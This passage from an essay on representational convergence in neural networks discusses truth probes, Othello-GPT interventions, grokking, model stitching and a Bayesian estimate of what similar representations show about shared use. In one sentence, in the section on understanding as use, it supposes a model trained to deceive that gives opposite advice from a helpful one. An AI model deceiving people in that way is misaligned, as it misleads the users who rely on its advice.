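But geometry alone is not enough for Beckmann and Queloz, who also expect a feature to have a causal role and cite interventions to show that it does. When researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. When researchers changed the state of a square in Othello-GPT's internal board, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Finding a similar internal board in a second model would be a good reason to try the same intervention there, but it would not guarantee the same result.

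Two versions of Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move, one from random legal games and the other from games between expert players. Both tracked the state of the board. Researchers altered each model's internal representation of each square and measured how much less likely the model's preferred move became. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were the ones that made the move legal. In the version trained on expert games, distant squares mattered too, as one would expect if the model had learned something about which moves are good. Models can therefore share a training objective and a representation yet use that representation differently.

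### Understanding as use

Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements for counting an internal state as a belief-like representation, and one of them is that the model uses it. Such a representation marks a sentence as true or false, and the model relies on this mark to decide what to write. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. The last column of the table adds what we would learn from finding a similar geometry in a second model.

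| Requirement | What it means | What a similar geometry in a second model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly correct on questions that the model should be able to answer | Good evidence, if the similarity covers the direction that separates true sentences from false ones |
| Coherence | The marks survive rewording and change as logic requires when a sentence is negated or combined with another | Evidence only if the comparison includes such sentences |
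| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across different subjects | Evidence only if a single map connects the two models across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the marks to produce its output | No direct evidence |

The choice of sentences matters because many other properties coincide with truth in a typical test. Azaria and Mitchell trained accurate probes for truth on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences about common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

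The same gap in a test could make convergence misleading. Suppose one model tracks whether a sentence is true, while another tracks whether its words usually appear together. Their representations could be almost identical on sentences without negations. A sentence such as "Paris is not the capital of France" would reveal the difference, because it is false even though its words usually appear together.

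An experimenter can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and observing the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the experimenter changes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should switch its advice to the newspaper.

Such tests are harder to interpret for beliefs than for grammatical number, because the effect of a belief on behaviour depends on what else drives the model. A model trained to be helpful and a model trained to deceive could both rely on the belief that umbrellas keep people dry, and yet give opposite advice. Under this standard, then, different behaviour does not rule out shared beliefs, just as similar representations do not establish them. (Theories that tie a state's content to its use raise a related problem,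 because two models might not even represent the same thing if they use their states differently.)

### What a model could do and what it does

A model's available capability is what a newly trained readout of some stated kind could achieve with its representations, and its exercised capability is what the model does unaided. If linear maps convert two models' representations into each other without loss, the models have the same available capability for linear readouts, but their exercised capabilities may still differ.

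A network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 shows how much accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data can differ within one model. The network soon gave the right answer to every sum in its training data, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%.

The researchers then looked at earlier stages of training. They disabled the general circuit for addition to see how well the network did by memory alone, and disabled everything else to see how well the circuit did alone. The circuit formed before accuracy on new sums reached its final level. The final improvement came while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was removing the memorised answers. For a time, the network contained a working method for new sums but did not reliably output the answers that method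 produced. A suitable readout could presumably have recovered those answers.

Beckmann and Queloz describe two 2025 studies of syllogisms in language models. The models contained a circuit that processed the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to content often overrode it. The models were less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than a valid argument of similar form about apples, edible fruits and fruits. Two models could both contain the logical circuit, with similar representations, and still differ in how often it determines the answer. Their exercised capabilities would then differ, although a readout trained on either model's representations might judge validity equally well.

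A newly trained map can also create an ability that neither model has alone. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Merullo and colleagues stitched a vision model to a language model with a single linear map. The combined system could answer questions about pictures and write captions for them, even though the vision model could not produce text and the language model could not process pictures.

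The experiment shows that the vision model's representations hold much of the information needed to describe a picture, in a form that a language model can use after a simple conversion. But it would be odd to say that either model could already describe pictures. Huh and colleagues stress that a language model cannot immediately process raw images. They compare this to a question William Molyneux asked in 1688, whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. They answer that the person could not at first, but would soon learn to connect the new sights with shapes already familiar by touch, and they cite evidence from children born blind who later gained sight.

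This distinction matters particularly when comparing models across training objectives, because the objective also determines what a model learns to output. A contrastive vision model learns to produce vectors, not text, and an autoregressive model needs further training before it can generate text by filling in hidden tokens. Even if such models encoded the same information, their unaided abilities would differ.

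Convergence itself sometimes accounts for more of the compatibility between networks. Huh and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Moschella and colleagues for joining two networks without training a map between them. The method translates between their representations using the similarities between inputs, which both networks share. A network that encodes text in one language, such as English, could then work with a readout trained on another, such as French. Since no map was trained, the compatibility must have come from the representations. This is better evidence that one model's readout can use another model's information, although it concerns two networks combined and not what each would do alone.

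### Convergence from shared data and architecture

Models may also converge because they learned from similar data or have similar designs. Bangachev and colleagues tested the first possibility by comparing language models with text embedding models, which turn passages into vectors. The two kinds of model represented common words more similarly than rare ones, which the researchers attribute to sampling error. If each model's error for a word shrinks with the square root of the number of times it has seen the word, a word that is a hundred times as frequent has about a tenth of the error. Both models therefore approach the same representation as they see more examples.

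This explanation does not require the data to be true. Suppose most texts that mention the Great Wall of China repeat the myth that it is visible from the Moon. More text would then give two models increasingly precise and similar representations of a falsehood. Huh and colleagues accept something similar for social biases. They expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately, which would not eliminate them. Usama and Chang found higher similarity on hard questions about common misconceptions. This would fit convergence on shared errors, but it does not show that the models gave the same wrong answers.

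It is harder to tell whether models converge because they reflect the same reality or because they share a design. Most developers build on the same few architectures, partly because these run well on available chips, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this may contribute to convergence. They add that researchers often aim for systems that reason as people do, which could favour human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

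Training objectives still matter. Bangachev and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that models with similar objectives align more closely than models with different ones. They attribute this to each objective weighting an object's attributes differently. For instance, predicting the next word in a recipe may make a tomato's taste important, while sorting photographs makes its colour important. Two models could both represent taste and colour but weight them differently.

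### How much should convergence change one's mind?

The value of convergence as evidence depends on how often it occurs without shared use. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that two models use some piece of information in the same way. Suppose also that 90% of pairs with shared use have similar representations, and that 80% of pairs without shared use do too. These percentages are only an illustration, not estimates from any study. If the researcher then finds that the two models have similar representations, the probability of shared use becomes

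$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.45}{0.85} \approx 0.53$$

Finding that a pair has similar representations raises the probability of shared use from 50% to only 53%, even though nearly all pairs with shared use have similar representations. If just 10% of pairs without shared use had similar representations, the same finding would raise the probability to 90%.

The dispute about convergence is largely about that second percentage. It will be low if hard tasks leave few ways to succeed, because few capable models will then have similar representations but use them differently. It will be high if shared data and architecture produce similar representations anyway. The result that noise in a network's weights favours task-specific representations may help explain why models with the same function converge, but it does not show that models with different functions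 do not converge.

Repeating the measurement adds limited evidence. With the original percentages, ten independent findings of this kind would raise the probability from 50% to about 76%. Ten similarity scores for the same pair of models would raise it by less, because they are not independent and shared data would increase most of them together.

With the same percentages, finding dissimilar representations would be more informative. They would occur in 10% of pairs with shared use and 20% of pairs without it, so finding them would lower the probability of shared use from 50% to 33%.

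### What convergence does support

Convergence is good evidence against the view that a training objective limits a model to one kind of information. Sceptics sometimes argue that a language model cannot really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but people came to track the truth about many things because doing so was useful. Similarly, predicting text may lead a model to represent facts about the world. In the colour experiment, for example, a model trained on text arranged colours much as people see them.

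A probe can also show, using only one model, that an objective did not prevent the model from acquiring a particular piece of information. Comparing representations doesn't require researchers to choose the property in advance, but it does require a reference model that already holds the information and a measure sensitive enough to detect its absence, which CKA sometimes is not. Convergence also doesn't show that models learn the information equally quickly, or from equally little data, under two objectives. Huh and colleagues similarly say that methods may differ greatly in efficiency even if they all lead to the same representation.

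Models with different representations can be equally capable. Among Huh and colleagues' vision models, weak models tended to have more varied representations than strong ones, so an unusual representation may be weak evidence that a general-purpose model is less capable. But networks with identical outputs can have very different geometries, and a specialized model may do well with a representation suited only to its own task. For example, a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane might both be excellent but have very different representations.

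A low alignment score can also reflect the inputs. When Huh and colleagues gave language models longer and more detailed captions, the models' representations aligned better with those of vision models processing the corresponding pictures, even though the language models and their abilities had not changed.

Training for a particular skill may even reduce convergence. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, aligned unusually well with language models, but they aligned less well after further training to classify photographs.
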